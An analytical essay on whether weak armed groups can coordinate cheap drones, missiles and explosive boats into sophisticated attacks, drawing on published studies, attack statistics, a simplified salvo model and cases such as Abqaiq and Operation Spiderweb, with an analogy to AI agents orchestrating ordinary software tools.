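# Can Weak Actors Combine Cheap Autonomous Systems into Sophisticated Attacks?

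## What simple systems, coordination and autonomy mean here

Over roughly the past decade, armed groups without an air force have attacked armies, ships, airports and oil plants with cheap drones, missiles and explosive boats. Such groups are weak actors, meaning they have far less money, skill and equipment than the opponents they attack. Some of their attacks did damage that once required a national military, and analysts disagree about why. The groups may have learned to make simple weapons arrive together, or a government may have given them the weapons and training. It is also possible that plain attacks, such as one drone against a badly guarded target, were enough.

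The same disagreement now extends to software. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. It can direct many ordinary programs that each look harmless, and a person with little skill might use an agent to run an operation that used to need a team.

### The weapons

The cheapest of the weapons is the quadcopter, a four-rotor drone of the kind photographers buy. Armed groups use it to drop a small munition and, if it survives, fly it back to use again. An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small drone whose pilot sees through its camera and often flies it straight into the target. A one-way attack drone is any drone that flies into its target and explodes. Many FPV drones fit that description, but the term usually refers to larger, long-range winged drones, especially the Iranian Shahed-136. A Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000, according to Scientific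 American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, while a missile of similar range can cost more than $1 million.

A cruise missile flies under power all the way to its target, like an aircraft, and is usually much faster than a drone. A ballistic missile climbs on a rocket and then falls along an arc. Neither is cheap or simple, but they matter here because groups with a state sponsor (a government that gives an armed group weapons, parts, training or intelligence) have fired them alongside drones. Explosive boats are small uncrewed craft that blow up against a ship.

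The boundaries between these categories are unclear. *Rogues with Robots* (Moreland, 2025) counts any unmanned vehicle or device as a drone if a person can control it remotely or if it can guide itself or carry out programmed tasks. Read literally, this definition includes explosive boats and cruise missiles. Unclear boundaries also affect the statistics. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) left two strikes in Burkina Faso out of its one-way category because the reporting did not make clear whether the drones had flown into their targets or dropped something on them.

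### How often armed groups use drones

Haugstvedt (2024), in *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets*, used open sources to identify 1,122 armed drone attacks by violent non-state groups between 2006 and 2023. All but 13 came after 2016, and 91.3% took place in the Middle East and North Africa. There were 252 attacks in 2017, mostly by Islamic State as it defended Mosul and Raqqa, but only 35 in 2018, after it had lost both cities. There were 129, 105, 206 and 116 in the next four years, and 265 in 2023, the highest count in the series. If Islamic State's defeat accounts for most of the 86% fall in 2018, the worldwide total probably depends more on a few active groups than on how many people can buy a drone.

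Hard (guarded) targets, such as military positions, accounted for 57.8% of all the attacks. Their share was 71.4% in the earlier version that Haugstvedt published in 2020, so the share of attacks on civilian and other soft targets has grown.

Drone use has spread since the series ended. ACLED, an organisation that records conflict events worldwide, counted 469 non-state armed groups that had used drones in an attack in the five years to 2025, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. Lyammouri and Milnes counted 245 incidents in seven countries of West and Central Africa between September 2023 and early July 2026. In Colombia, far from the old centre of drone use, ACLED counted 38 attacks in 2024 and 149 in 2025. The Guardian reported these counts alongside those of the Colombian defence ministry, which recorded 61 and 333.

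The last two figures are both careful counts for the same country and year, yet one is more than twice the other. Totals of this kind are therefore a better guide to the direction of a trend than to its size. They also count incidents rather than drones, so a lone quadcopter and a wave of two dozen each count as one, and the totals don't show whether the drones were coordinated.

### Massed launch, combined attack and swarm

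Strictly, a swarm is a group of drones that communicate and adjust to one another in flight, though newspapers use the word for almost any large group of drones. A massed launch is many weapons of one kind sent at about the same time. A combined attack uses different kinds of weapons or forces timed to act together, such as drones and missiles, or drones and infantry. All three can saturate a defence, which means that more threats arrive at once than it can engage. Saturation therefore doesn't prove that the attacking drones exchanged data.

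In June 2025 Iran sent more than 100 drones some 1,700 kilometres towards Israel. Their routes were fixed before launch, and they could not change course in response to events. According to Scientific American, military strategists sometimes call such a launch a rudimentary swarm. *Drone Swarms*, published by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, uses the term more narrowly. It notes that media accounts often describe Russia's group launches against Ukraine as swarms, although the drones do not coordinate with each other.

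Official bodies also disagree about what swarming means. DSIAC's *Defining Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) Swarms*, a notice from a US defence information centre, calls it a "debated term" within the Department of Defense. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, uses a broad description. Its *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023) covers technology that coordinates at least three drones, and up to thousands, on a shared mission with limited need for human attention. It lists control methods including flight paths programmed in advance, central control from a ground station or a single lead drone, and distributed control, in which the drones share information and collaborate.

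So at the lowest of GAO's levels, one station can direct all the drones, and they need not communicate with each other. Lyammouri and Milnes use "swarm" in this loose sense, the only sense that fits a rebel attack with about 25 drones at Gao, in Mali, in March 2026. They add that the US Department of Homeland Security and NATO define "swarm" more strictly, as drones that are autonomous and communicate in flight.

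The NATO half of that claim is doubtful, at least for the years before 2023. In *Defining the Swarm*, Haider and Schmidt (2022), officers at the NATO-accredited Joint Air Power Competence Centre, reported that the alliance had no official definition. They proposed defining a swarm as a formation of multiple entities that display coordinated behaviour towards an objective, which leaves out autonomy. They reasoned that an engineer who builds a swarm cares how the drones reach decisions, but a soldier who sees 20 of them coming cannot tell whether software, a flight plan or 20 pilots control them, and has to deal with 20 drones in any case. Haider and Schmidt would use narrower terms, such as "autonomous swarm", to describe how a swarm works internally.

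For a soldier under attack, that seems right. But the question about weak actors is about who or what does the coordinating and how much skill that takes, which the soldier cannot see. The strict sense is more useful for that question. *Swarming Drones*, by the drone analyst Kallenborn, defines a swarm similarly, as drones that collaborate to achieve shared objectives. By that standard, according to Kallenborn, the first state to use a swarm in combat was Israel, in May 2021.

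### Who or what does the coordinating

The oldest way to coordinate weapons is to plan the attack in advance. A commander sets the routes and times before launch, as Iran did with its drones in June 2025. This works with simple weapons, but nobody can correct a mistake in the plan once they are launched.

Another way is to use many human pilots. On 1 June 2025, in an operation called Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service flew 117 quadcopters at bombers parked on Russian air bases. Operators steered them remotely, with software ready to take over if a connection failed. The service says it hit 41 aircraft, and Scientific American reports that at least a dozen bombers were lost, even by conservative counts. Spiderweb was a state operation, and weaker actors are short of pilots. According to Small Wars Journal, a group that wants to fly 50 drones must either train more pilots or obtain technology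 that links the drones. Managing that many pilots is close to impossible for a small cell. A large, rich group might do it, although coordinating even a dozen is difficult.

The remaining way to coordinate systems is through software. In trials that began in 2021, the US Air Force dropped four bombs that communicated after release to assign targets among themselves. Little of this technology has been used in battle. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that current technology amounts to one operator running several vehicles, and that nobody has used swarms on any meaningful scale in Ukraine.

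Autonomy is a separate matter from coordination, though people often run the two together. Cheap autonomy means low-cost software or hardware that does work a trained person used to do, and there are at least four jobs it can take over:

- **Navigation:** getting the weapon to the area of the target.
- **Final approach:** recognising the target and closing on it.
- **Control of several vehicles:** letting one person run what used to need a crew for each. A 2007 study predicted that nobody could reliably control more than five at once, RUSI recalls; the figure today is 100.
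- **Planning of a campaign:** choosing what to attack, with what, in which order, and what to do after a failure. Software has so far taken a small piece of this, such as apps with which one team can plan routes for tens of long-range drones.

A weapon can have one of these abilities and lack the rest. Iran's drones navigated by themselves but did not coordinate in flight. The Spiderweb drones could finish an approach alone. Even if each drone in a group can recognise a bomber, two may both attack the same one unless they exchange data. Scientific American therefore seems wrong to treat the ability to finish an approach alone as the threshold at which a group of drones becomes more than a mass launch.

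### Agents, tools and orchestration

Suppose the secretary of a choir asks an AI agent to arrange a weekend trip for 30 singers. The agent reads the choir's shared calendar, looks up trains, compares hotels, enters the costs in a spreadsheet and drafts a letter to the members. The calendar, timetable, booking site and spreadsheet are its tools, all of them ordinary. Orchestration means choosing, ordering and linking tools to serve one goal, here a trip that everyone can afford. For a bigger job, the model might pass parts of the work to sub-agents, each with a narrower task. Scaffolding is the code and tools built around the model, which let it act over many steps.

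The ways of coordinating drones have counterparts in booking a trip. A script that runs the same five steps in the same order every time is a plan made in advance, and it fails when the hotel is full. Five volunteers could split the work, as pilots do. An agent that finds the hotel full can move the trip by a week and check the trains again. Haider and Schmidt's definition of a swarm leaves room for this comparison, since they chose the word "entities" partly so that the definition could one day cover coordinated computer programs.

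The people who run the booking site see only a reservation for 30. They do not need to know about the spreadsheet or the letter for a choir trip, but they would see just as little if the goal were harmful. The secretary has saved an evening or two, which is a small case of uplift. Uplift means how much more an actor can do with AI than without it. It is much harder to say how much uplift AI can give a weak actor who means harm.

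### Two senses of "sophisticated"

An attack can be sophisticated because it is hard to carry out, or people may call it sophisticated because its effect is large. In September 2019, 18 drones and seven cruise missiles struck the Abqaiq oil facilities in Saudi Arabia and temporarily shut down 5% of the world's oil supply. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, claimed the attack. Moreland writes that its sophistication and precision led most Western analysts to assume that the Iranian government had some part in it. The analysts meant that the attack was hard to carry out, and they doubted that the Houthis could have done it alone.

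Nine months earlier, according to Moreland, somebody had flown two drones around Gatwick airport, near London. Airlines cancelled more than 1,000 flights over 33 hours, 150,000 travellers had their plans disrupted, and the industry lost more than £50 million. Although the people responsible used only two drones, Moreland calls them "sophisticated operators". They were never caught, so Moreland is guessing at their skill, and seems to be judging it largely by the size of the disruption.

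The dispute about weak actors often confuses two senses of "sophisticated": how much skill an attack takes and how large its effects are. Someone who thinks cheap drones have made small groups formidable can cite the cost of the Gatwick closure, though it mostly shows that the airport was easy to close. A sceptic can correctly reply that anyone can fly two drones, but that doesn't make the disruption any smaller. Large effects are poor evidence of skill, and a well-coordinated attack may achieve very little. An AI agent could likewise guide its user through a technically difficult operation that gains nothing, or help with a crude one that costs the victims a great deal of money.

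### The three views

One view is that coordination makes cheap weapons effective, so low-cost software that coordinates them would give weak actors a power they now lack. A rival view is that weak actors are limited by state sponsorship, supply and organisational capacity (a group's ability to recruit, train, supply, plan and learn), and that better software does little to replace these. A third view is that simple attacks on poorly defended targets do most of the harm, and that defences eventually catch up with more elaborate attacks.

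## The view that coordination makes cheap weapons effective

Most people who think coordination makes cheap weapons effective write about the future of the American military, and they mention weak actors mainly as a warning. They argue that accurate weapons are now cheap enough for weak actors to own in large numbers, and that weapons used together achieve more than the same weapons used one at a time. The second claim, about coordination, would matter much less without the first.

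### Precise mass

Accuracy used to be rare and expensive. In the Second World War, fewer than 20% of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of their targets, according to *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024). Late in the Cold War, the United States solved this problem by using satellites and aircraft to find targets, bombers and submarines to carry weapons towards them, and guided munitions to hit them. Hardly anyone could copy this system, because it required having all the pieces at once, most of them expensive, as well as highly trained people and a doctrine for using it. The United States still had a near-monopoly on long-range precision strike in the early 2010s.

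Horowitz and Schwartz argue that commercial manufacturing, commercial satellites and AI have since put the basics within reach of weak states and armed groups. They call the result "precise mass", meaning uncrewed weapons that are accurate and cheap enough to use in large numbers. Horowitz (2026), in *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There*, goes further, writing that "all actors" can now strike accurately at lower cost. That seems too sweeping, because cheap parts remove much of the expense but an attacker still needs trained people and doctrine.

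Precise mass clearly lets an attacker afford more failures. Ukraine has shot down a high percentage of Russia's Shahed drones, yet Horowitz and Schwartz estimate that a success rate of 10 or 20% is financially sustainable. If a Shahed costs $50,000, the top of its price range, and one in ten arrives, each arrival costs $500,000, about half the price of a missile of similar range. The missile would usually do more damage, but it wouldn't always arrive either. The United States seems to find these costs attractive too, since in its 2026 war with Iran it fielded a drone that it had reverse-engineered from the Shahed.

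The longest-standing advocate of small, cheap weapons is probably Hammes, a retired Marine colonel at the US National Defense University. *Technologies Converge and Power Diffuses* (Hammes, 2016) compares today's warships and fighter jets to the battleships of the 1930s. Between the world wars, navies increased the size of their battleships from 27,000 tons to more than 71,000 and improved their guns, armour and speed, but did not fundamentally change what a battleship could do. Aircraft were slow and lightly armed in 1914, but they dominated the Pacific war by 1941, and by the middle of 1942 battleships were nearly irrelevant. Hammes expects many small, smart weapons to overwhelm a few complex ones in the same way.

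The comparison supports the claim that many small weapons can beat a few big ones, but it is much weaker support for the claim that this helps weak actors. The carrier aircraft of 1942 belonged to the United States and Japan, two of the world's largest naval powers, which could replace heavy losses of aircraft and pilots. In the five big carrier battles of the war, the Americans lost an average of 40% of their aircraft and the Japanese 60%, according to *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (Hughes, 1992).

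Mass also requires more than numbers. An essay from the Hoover Institution describes it as a combination of scale and focus, and cites the Prussian theorist Clausewitz, who thought the central problem of command was where to concentrate force. Cheap manufacturing provides the scale, but someone or something still has to get the weapons to the right place at the right moment. Hammes expected autonomy to make this manageable, arguing that drones that need no human intervention could operate in very large numbers.

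Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek (2022), in *Swarming Terror*, apply the argument to terrorists. They write that, at the most basic level, five drones can do five times the damage of one. They expect the real gain to be larger, because many drone defences cope badly with several drones at once and some attackers need only one to arrive. But they think control is hard, and cite an estimate that a pilot's performance collapses when flying more than about four drones at once. On this account, drones are easy to get but coordination is scarce, so software that lets one person run 100 vehicles, the figure RUSI gives for today, ought to matter a great deal.

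Their evidence is indirect, however. *A Plague of Locusts?* (2023), the longer study behind the article, argues from research on terrorist innovation, suicide bombing, airpower and unconventional weapons. That was sensible when there were few attacks to study, but it shows why multi-drone attacks should work rather than how well they have worked.

### Components and whole systems

In 2025 Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, tried to forecast what terrorists would adopt from the war in Ukraine. They think terrorist drone use changes in bursts. Groups experimented with little success from the 1990s to 2014. Islamic State then armed large numbers of shop-bought drones, and from 2018 most other groups copied it without going much further. The Houthis were the main exception. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage expect the war in Ukraine to set off the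 next burst.

Their framework separates changes in what drones can do, which they call the component level, from changes in drones as complete products, which they call the system level. At the component level they track three capabilities, each with two sides:

| Capability | One side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Making more drones at a lower cost each | Using more of them, more often |
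| Speed | How fast a drone flies | How fast people and software decide |
| Range | How far a drone can fly | How far away its operator can be |

They then plot each capability against the impact and surprise it could give an attacker. At the system level, capable commercial drones are getting cheaper and easier to use. The two levels reinforce each other. A lower price lets a group collect a fleet, and simpler controls let the group operate it with less training.

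Ukraine has demonstrated all three capabilities. By March 2024 its military was acquiring at least 50,000 FPV drones a month, at a few hundred dollars each. Some of its artillery units hit targets within two or three minutes of a drone spotting them, a process that used to take hours. In July 2024 it attacked an airfield more than 1,700 kilometres away. Ukraine did this as a state at war, with a large budget and foreign backers. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage say that much of the technology is commercial and that anyone can study the methods online, but they don't claim that terrorists will match Ukraine's results.

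This framework has no separate row for coordination, which falls partly under scale, when many drones fly together, and partly under speed of decision. This makes it hard to tell whether coordination itself makes the difference, since a group that acquires more, faster and longer-ranged drones will do better for several reasons at once. The paper borrows the term "stack" from the defence analyst Stacie Pettyjohn for a set of drones that do different jobs over the same area, with people passing information between them. It reports that in early 2025 there were stacks in Ukraine but no true swarms, and it expects terrorist groups to begin with stacks as well.

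### Four ways that acting together could help

Holders of this view most often mention saturation as the mechanism. Hammes (2025), in *We Can't Buy Our Way Out*, predicts that the "sheer numbers" of missiles and long-range drones now in production will overwhelm warships' defences. He adds that a ship has little margin for error, citing a study which found that an average of 1.2 cruise missile hits put a ship out of action between 1967 and 1994. A cruise missile usually hits much harder than a small drone, though, so the figure doesn't apply to the cheapest weapons.

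A combined attack can also divide the defenders' attention. Horowitz wants the US Navy to buy small autonomous ships partly because they would complicate China's planning by giving it more targets and more directions to worry about. The same should hold when a weak actor faces a strong one. A commander who has to watch for drones, missiles and fast boats must split sensors and crews between them, and may misjudge which threat is the serious one. Horowitz's example is that Iran could use all three in the Strait of Hormuz, which shows what worries naval planners more than what has worked. The argument also depends on the defenders sharing something, such as a crew or a commander. If separate crews with their own weapons guard the air and the water, an attacker who splits a force between the two faces more defence in total.

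Coordination needs less exact timing when one drone with a camera finds the target and a separate weapon hits it. Islamic State worked this way in Mosul, where it used drones to pick routes for vehicle bombs and to correct artillery fire. HSToday's *From Autonomy to Swarms* describes a more elaborate future version, in which some drones in a swarm gather intelligence and others film the attack for propaganda. The simple version makes better use of weapons that a group already owns, and it needs little more than a pilot who can talk to the people with the weapons. It is probably the easiest kind of coordination for a weak actor and the one that least needs new software.

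Cheap weapons also impose costs on the defender. Horowitz and Schwartz call it a losing proposition over time to destroy drones worth tens of thousands of dollars with missiles worth a million. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage draw a comparison with the roadside bombs of Iraq and Afghanistan, which cost little but made both wars far more expensive for the United States. An attacker can impose these costs without hitting anything. By March 2025, the Houthis had not yet hit an American warship in the Red Sea, but the US military had spent more than $1 billion protecting vessels there.

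Comparing the price of a drone with the price of an interceptor is a bit misleading because it leaves out the value of what the interceptor protects. A million-dollar missile that saves a ship is well worth its price. The exchange becomes a problem when the defender runs short of missiles or money, which may take a long campaign if the defender is a rich state. Exhausting a defence also doesn't need much coordination. Twenty drones sent on 20 different nights use up at least as many interceptors as 20 sent together, and more if the defence can't fire at every drone in a large group. Spreading weapons out may therefore be a better way to exhaust a defence, although sending them together is better for getting past it.

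### A simplified salvo model

Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, worked out equations that make the claim about timing more exact. They have become a standard way of understanding missile combat at sea, according to Wills (2022). In an old-fashioned gun battle, ships wear each other down gradually. Missiles come in a few large pulses, and what counts is how much of each pulse is left after the defence has done its work. Hughes's student Cares defined effective combat power as "the attacker's pulse minus the defender's actions", according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1991). In Hughes's notation, when fleet A fires at fleet B,

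ships that B loses = (αA − b₃B) ÷ b₁

Here A and B are the numbers of ships. Each A ship fires α well-aimed missiles, each B ship can destroy b₃ of them, and b₁ hits put a B ship out of action. If the defence can destroy more missiles than arrive, the loss is zero.

Cowden, in *Distributed Maritime Operations*, works through an example with six identical ships on each side. Each ship fires eight missiles and can stop six, and 2.64 hits put it out of action. If one fleet fires all 48 of its missiles together, the other fleet stops 36, and the remaining 12 put about 4.5 ships out of action. If the attacking fleet instead splits into two groups of three that fire at different times, each group sends 24 missiles against a defence that can stop 36, and nothing gets through. The two groups can be far apart and still do as well as a single fleet if their missiles arrive together. Cowden concludes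 that a divided force that can't coordinate its fire will lose "in every scenario".

In Hughes's basic equation the defence stops everything up to its limit and nothing beyond it. For cheap drones it's more realistic to let a few slip past even when the defence is coping. Suppose that n weapons arrive together, that the defence can engage c of them, and that each engagement succeeds with probability p. The expected number getting through, meaning the average over many such attacks, is

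n − p × min(n, c)

where min(n, c) is the smaller of n and c.

Suppose c is 10 and p is 0.9. If 10 weapons arrive together, the defence engages all of them and stops nine on average, so one gets through. If two such groups arrive far enough apart for the defence to recover, two weapons get through. If all 20 arrive together, the defence still stops only nine on average, and 11 get through.

| How 20 weapons arrive | c | p | Expected number getting through |
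|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate groups of 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 2 |
| All together | 10 | 0.9 | 11 |
| Two separate groups of 10, better weapons | 10 | 0.8 | 4 |
| All together, better weapons | 10 | 0.8 | 12 |
| All together, larger defence | 20 | 0.9 | 2 |

If the groups arrive separately, better weapons that cut p to 0.8 get two more through. Timing the groups to arrive together gets nine more through. To match that with quality alone, the attacker would need weapons good enough to cut p to 0.45, half its original value. Timing has the larger effect because each of the first 10 weapons to arrive together adds only 0.1 to the expected number getting through, while each one beyond that ceiling adds 1. Against such an attack, the defender gains more from raising c than from raising p. Even a perfect success rate would let 10 of the 20 through, while doubling c to 20 would cut the number to two.

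So timing can matter more than quality, but the numbers are invented and the result depends on several assumptions. One is that the attack is big enough, since with 10 weapons or fewer, the same number get through however they arrive. Another is that the target has a defence, since without one all 20 get through either way.

Another assumption is that the limit on what defenders can stop is fixed and resets between attacks. This is often fair for ships, whose crews, Cowden notes, can often reload close-range defences before the next salvo. But if defenders are short of ammunition, repeated attacks can succeed without coordinated timing. If they have only 10 shots and no resupply coming, the first group of 10 weapons uses up the shots, the second meets no resistance, and 11 weapons get through.

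The model also assumes that the weapons all arrive at exactly the same time and that none fail on the way. If five of the 20 arrive late, the expected number getting through falls from 11 to 6.5. If 10 instead break down or get lost, it falls to one, the same as if the remaining 10 had arrived in two separate groups of five. Attackers with unreliable drones and poor timing could therefore lose most of the benefit of coordination.

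Hughes was aware of such problems. In a fuller version of his equations, he multiplied each side's striking power by factors between 0 and 1 for scouting and training. Better training can therefore bring a force closer to the full striking power of its weapons, but not beyond it. He left out a separate term for command and control because it affects so many of the other terms. Cares tested the equations against 275 simulated battles and found that friction, such as several ships choosing the same target, was one of the main reasons the results differed.

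More elaborate models have similar problems. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) simulates a swarm of 50 attackers against 1 to 70 defenders and looks for the smallest number of defenders that would make the target almost certain to survive. The paper cautions that this number depends on which model of losses is used. Hughes thought that no model, however detailed, could predict a battle, because nobody knows the right inputs until it is over.

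A large launch doesn't necessarily saturate a defence, either. On 26 November 2024 Russia sent 188 drones at Ukraine, a record at the time. According to press reports that Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage cite, Ukrainian defenders shot down 76 and diverted 95 by electronic means, and 17 evaded them. Those 17 were 9% of the launch, close to the 10% that get through in the example when the defence isn't saturated. The drones headed for most regions of the country in a single night, so they met many separate defences, few of which probably faced more drones than they could engage.

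### What the view predicts

If coordination makes cheap weapons effective, combined attacks should do better per weapon than single ones. In the worked example, 55% of the weapons get through when they arrive together and 10% when they arrive in two groups. Under the model, the difference should be large when an attack exceeds what the target's defence can engage, and it should disappear at undefended targets. A fair test would compare attacks by the same group on similar defences, because groups that can combine weapons may also have better weapons, more training and a state sponsor.

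If this view is right, combined attacks should also spread to weaker groups as coordination gets easier. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, makes a similar claim about its own field, where it says orchestration now separates high-risk from low-risk actors. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* bases its case for rapid spread on the fact that the capability shown in Ukraine relies on commercial hardware and software that anyone can get. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage are more cautious. They doubt that a group without territory, a resilient supply chain or state help could sustain a large drone campaign. They think a patient group is more likely to stockpile drones and use them in one big attack or a short series within the next several years.

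This narrower forecast is easier to check. The best evidence for it would be a group with no sponsor and only a few pilots that flew many more drones at once than it had pilots, and did more damage per drone than before.

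## The view that sponsors, training and supply set the limit

Sceptics doubt that such a group will appear soon. They accept that drones and software are cheap, but argue that most groups would need years of practice or help from a state sponsor to build an organisation that can make these tools work together.

### Trains without a railway

*The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), by the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, distinguishes between making an advanced weapon and adopting it. Making one takes laboratories, test sites and experience that a manufacturer can't easily borrow from another field, while adopting one takes organisation and infrastructure. They found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt surveillance drones, unmanned combat aircraft and loitering munitions, which wait in the air for a target.

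*Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016), an article for The Diplomat, compares counting a country's drones to counting its trains in the early 20th century while ignoring its railways. For drones, the supporting infrastructure is mostly people. A single high-end drone such as the American Reaper needs 300 to 600 skilled staff on the ground, according to *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2016). Israel had flown drones since the 1970s but worked out how to exploit them fully only after it fought poorly against the Lebanese armed movement Hezbollah in 2006. Iraq's first drone strike killed Iraqi soldiers instead of Islamic State fighters.

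Later events have undercut some of these claims. In 2016 Gilli and Gilli wrote that Turkey had failed to build its own version of the Predator, the Reaper's predecessor, and was trying to buy Reapers. Four years later Azerbaijan used Turkish armed drones in a war. Gilli and Gilli also thought that mortars and car bombs were much more cost-effective for terrorists than drones. Many groups evidently came to disagree, since nearly all the attacks in Haugstvedt's count came after 2016.

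Their examples are also a poor guide to quadcopters, because a quadcopter doesn't need 300 people. Gilli and Gilli asked whether drones would shift military power between states, and a weak actor needs much less capability than that to burn a few aircraft or close an airport. The railway comparison still seems right for larger efforts, such as a campaign that has to continue after the first drones are gone.

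### Drones in three wars

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, tested similar claims against the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory that Armenia and Azerbaijan fought over in 2020. They argue that air warfare has been a contest between hiding and finding since the 1960s, because anything the enemy detects is likely to be destroyed. Doing well takes skilled crews and expensive supporting systems, and drones don't remove the need for either.

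Nagorno-Karabakh is the hardest of the three cases for this view, since many commentators credited drones with Azerbaijan's victory. But Azerbaijan had a sponsor in Turkey, which provided drones, other equipment and skilled troops to operate them. By some accounts, Turkish commanders also oversaw the drone campaign. In the most important battle, for the city of Shusha, fog prevented Azerbaijan from using drones against Armenian armoured vehicles. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers, who had marched for five days to get there, fought for the city at close range. If drones were the obvious weapon of the weak, Armenia, as the weaker side, should have relied on them more. But it had only a modest drone fleet and eventually turned to ballistic missiles.

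Calcara and colleagues think that drones add a great deal to a force that already has artillery, aircraft and trained people, and much less to one that doesn't. But their study concentrates on drones heavier than 600 kilograms, so it is only indirect evidence about the small drones that most armed groups fly.

Myanmar offers some evidence about smaller drones, since resistance groups there used commercial and home-made ones to gain an advantage over the army's bases and supply lines. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the military government then reduced but did not eliminate that advantage with Chinese and Russian support. Sponsorship mattered, but it helped the stronger side, and the resistance had gained its advantage with cheap equipment.

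### Money and organisational change

Horowitz, who developed much of the case for precise mass, also devised the theory that sceptics find most useful. Horowitz's 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, calls it adoption-capacity theory. The theory holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes to adopt and how much an organisation has to change to use it. An actor adopts the innovation successfully if it can meet both demands.

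| Innovation | Money needed | Organisational change needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | High | High | Most countries preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles |
| Nuclear weapons | High, but falling | Low | Major powers gained most, and falling costs let in some others |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it, while several older groups did not |

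Suicide bombing is the most relevant case because it shows that a cheap method can still be hard to adopt. A group has to find people willing to kill themselves, accept the loss of their skills and persuade its own leadership. The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA were among the most successful groups of the previous era, but none of them adopted the method in the short to medium term, according to Horowitz's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (FPRI, 2008). Fatah, part of the PLO, adopted it almost two decades after others had introduced it.

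This example gives the sceptics less support than it first appears to. The three groups had plenty of experience and structure, and in Horowitz's account their established routines held them back. A new group with no routines to abandon might adopt cheap drones faster than an old one. It would still need to learn how to use them, and Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* found that links between groups also affect what they adopt. Al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members but still sent people to learn from Hezbollah.

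Gilli and Gilli agree that organisation limits the spread of drones, but they dispute Horowitz's statistics on suicide bombing. Horowitz compared 233 terrorist groups and treated older ones as less flexible. In *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, Gilli and Gilli point out that he measured age from a group's founding to 2006, whether or not it still existed. A group that formed in 1983 and lasted a year therefore counted as 23 years old. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the method was already famous. When Gilli and Gilli controlled for how strong a reason each group had to use suicide bombing, the effect of age was no longer statistically significant in seven of their nine models.

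They also object more broadly that Horowitz's data can't distinguish groups that don't want a new method from groups that can't adopt it. The same problem arises with drones. An armed group that never attempts a combined attack may lack the skill, or it may be getting what it wants from roadside bombs.

Horowitz now puts more weight on low prices, and in *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web Shows Future of Drone Warfare* describes precise mass as within reach of "almost any state or militant group". This fits the theory, which implies that an innovation spreads faster if it becomes cheaper or requires less organisational change. But Horowitz also insists in the 2010 book that a military innovation is a whole system for applying force, and a group that can carry out one accurate strike may not have one. The sceptics' case therefore depends largely on whether autonomy reduces the organisational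 change required as much as manufacturing has reduced the price.

### Why some armed groups fight well

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues that an armed group's ability to fight like a regular army depends on how mature its institutions are and how much it stands to lose. Conventional fighting requires specialists, such as infantry and artillery crews, to rely on each other in complicated ways, which guerrilla warfare doesn't. The most demanding methods require both mature institutions and high stakes. If a group has rival factions, their fighters may not coordinate, according to Open Magazine's review of Biddle's work. Leaders who expect to die if they lose will pay for costly training.

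Biddle's book draws on 137 interviews with participants in campaigns in Croatia, Israel, Iraq, Lebanon and Somalia. One of its main cases is the 2006 war, in which Hezbollah mounted a conventional defence of southern Lebanon and inflicted unexpectedly heavy casualties on Israel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Guerillas, Warlords, and Militias Fight More Like State Armies, Warns Stephen Biddle*, Biddle attributes this partly to Hezbollah's formal institutions, in which authority came more from position than from personality. Hezbollah also believed that its existence was at stake.

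Biddle's argument differs from the one about sponsors. He thinks a group's internal politics matter more than its equipment, which implies that a government can't make a divided group effective just by sending it weapons. A united group might also do well with little outside help. Hezbollah's case doesn't show whether politics or equipment matters more, because the group had both strong institutions and modern guided anti-tank weapons.

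Biddle's argument is about ground combat, but it probably extends to combined attacks. A group that wants drones, missiles and boats to arrive together needs several teams that trust each other's timing, while a single drone needs one competent pilot. Biddle also treats institutions as nearly fixed, because they can take a century to change. Software changes much faster, so if it can coordinate the teams, the theory may apply to fewer kinds of attack.

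### Operation Spider's Web

Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian bombers, used cheap drones, but a state intelligence service, the Security Service of Ukraine, ran it. Each drone cost around $2,000, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), so the 117 that flew cost about $234,000. The service says in *'Spider Web' is the result of a unique symbiosis* that it delivered 150 drones to Russia. Some of the other 33 may have been lost on the way, since Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that the munitions for a fifth airbase exploded before reaching it.

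The preparation took 18 months. The service set up a logistics company in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, rented offices and warehouses, bought five trucks and hired drivers. Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*, which summarises an investigation by the Wall Street Journal, adds that a married couple did much of the work inside Russia after the service vetted them. The service also screened the drivers, who didn't know what they were carrying. Some of its best pilots flew the drones, after months of practising all day.

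Even so, the plan nearly failed. One driver found the drones, and the head of the service had to help invent an explanation. Another driver died when a fire and explosion destroyed the load.

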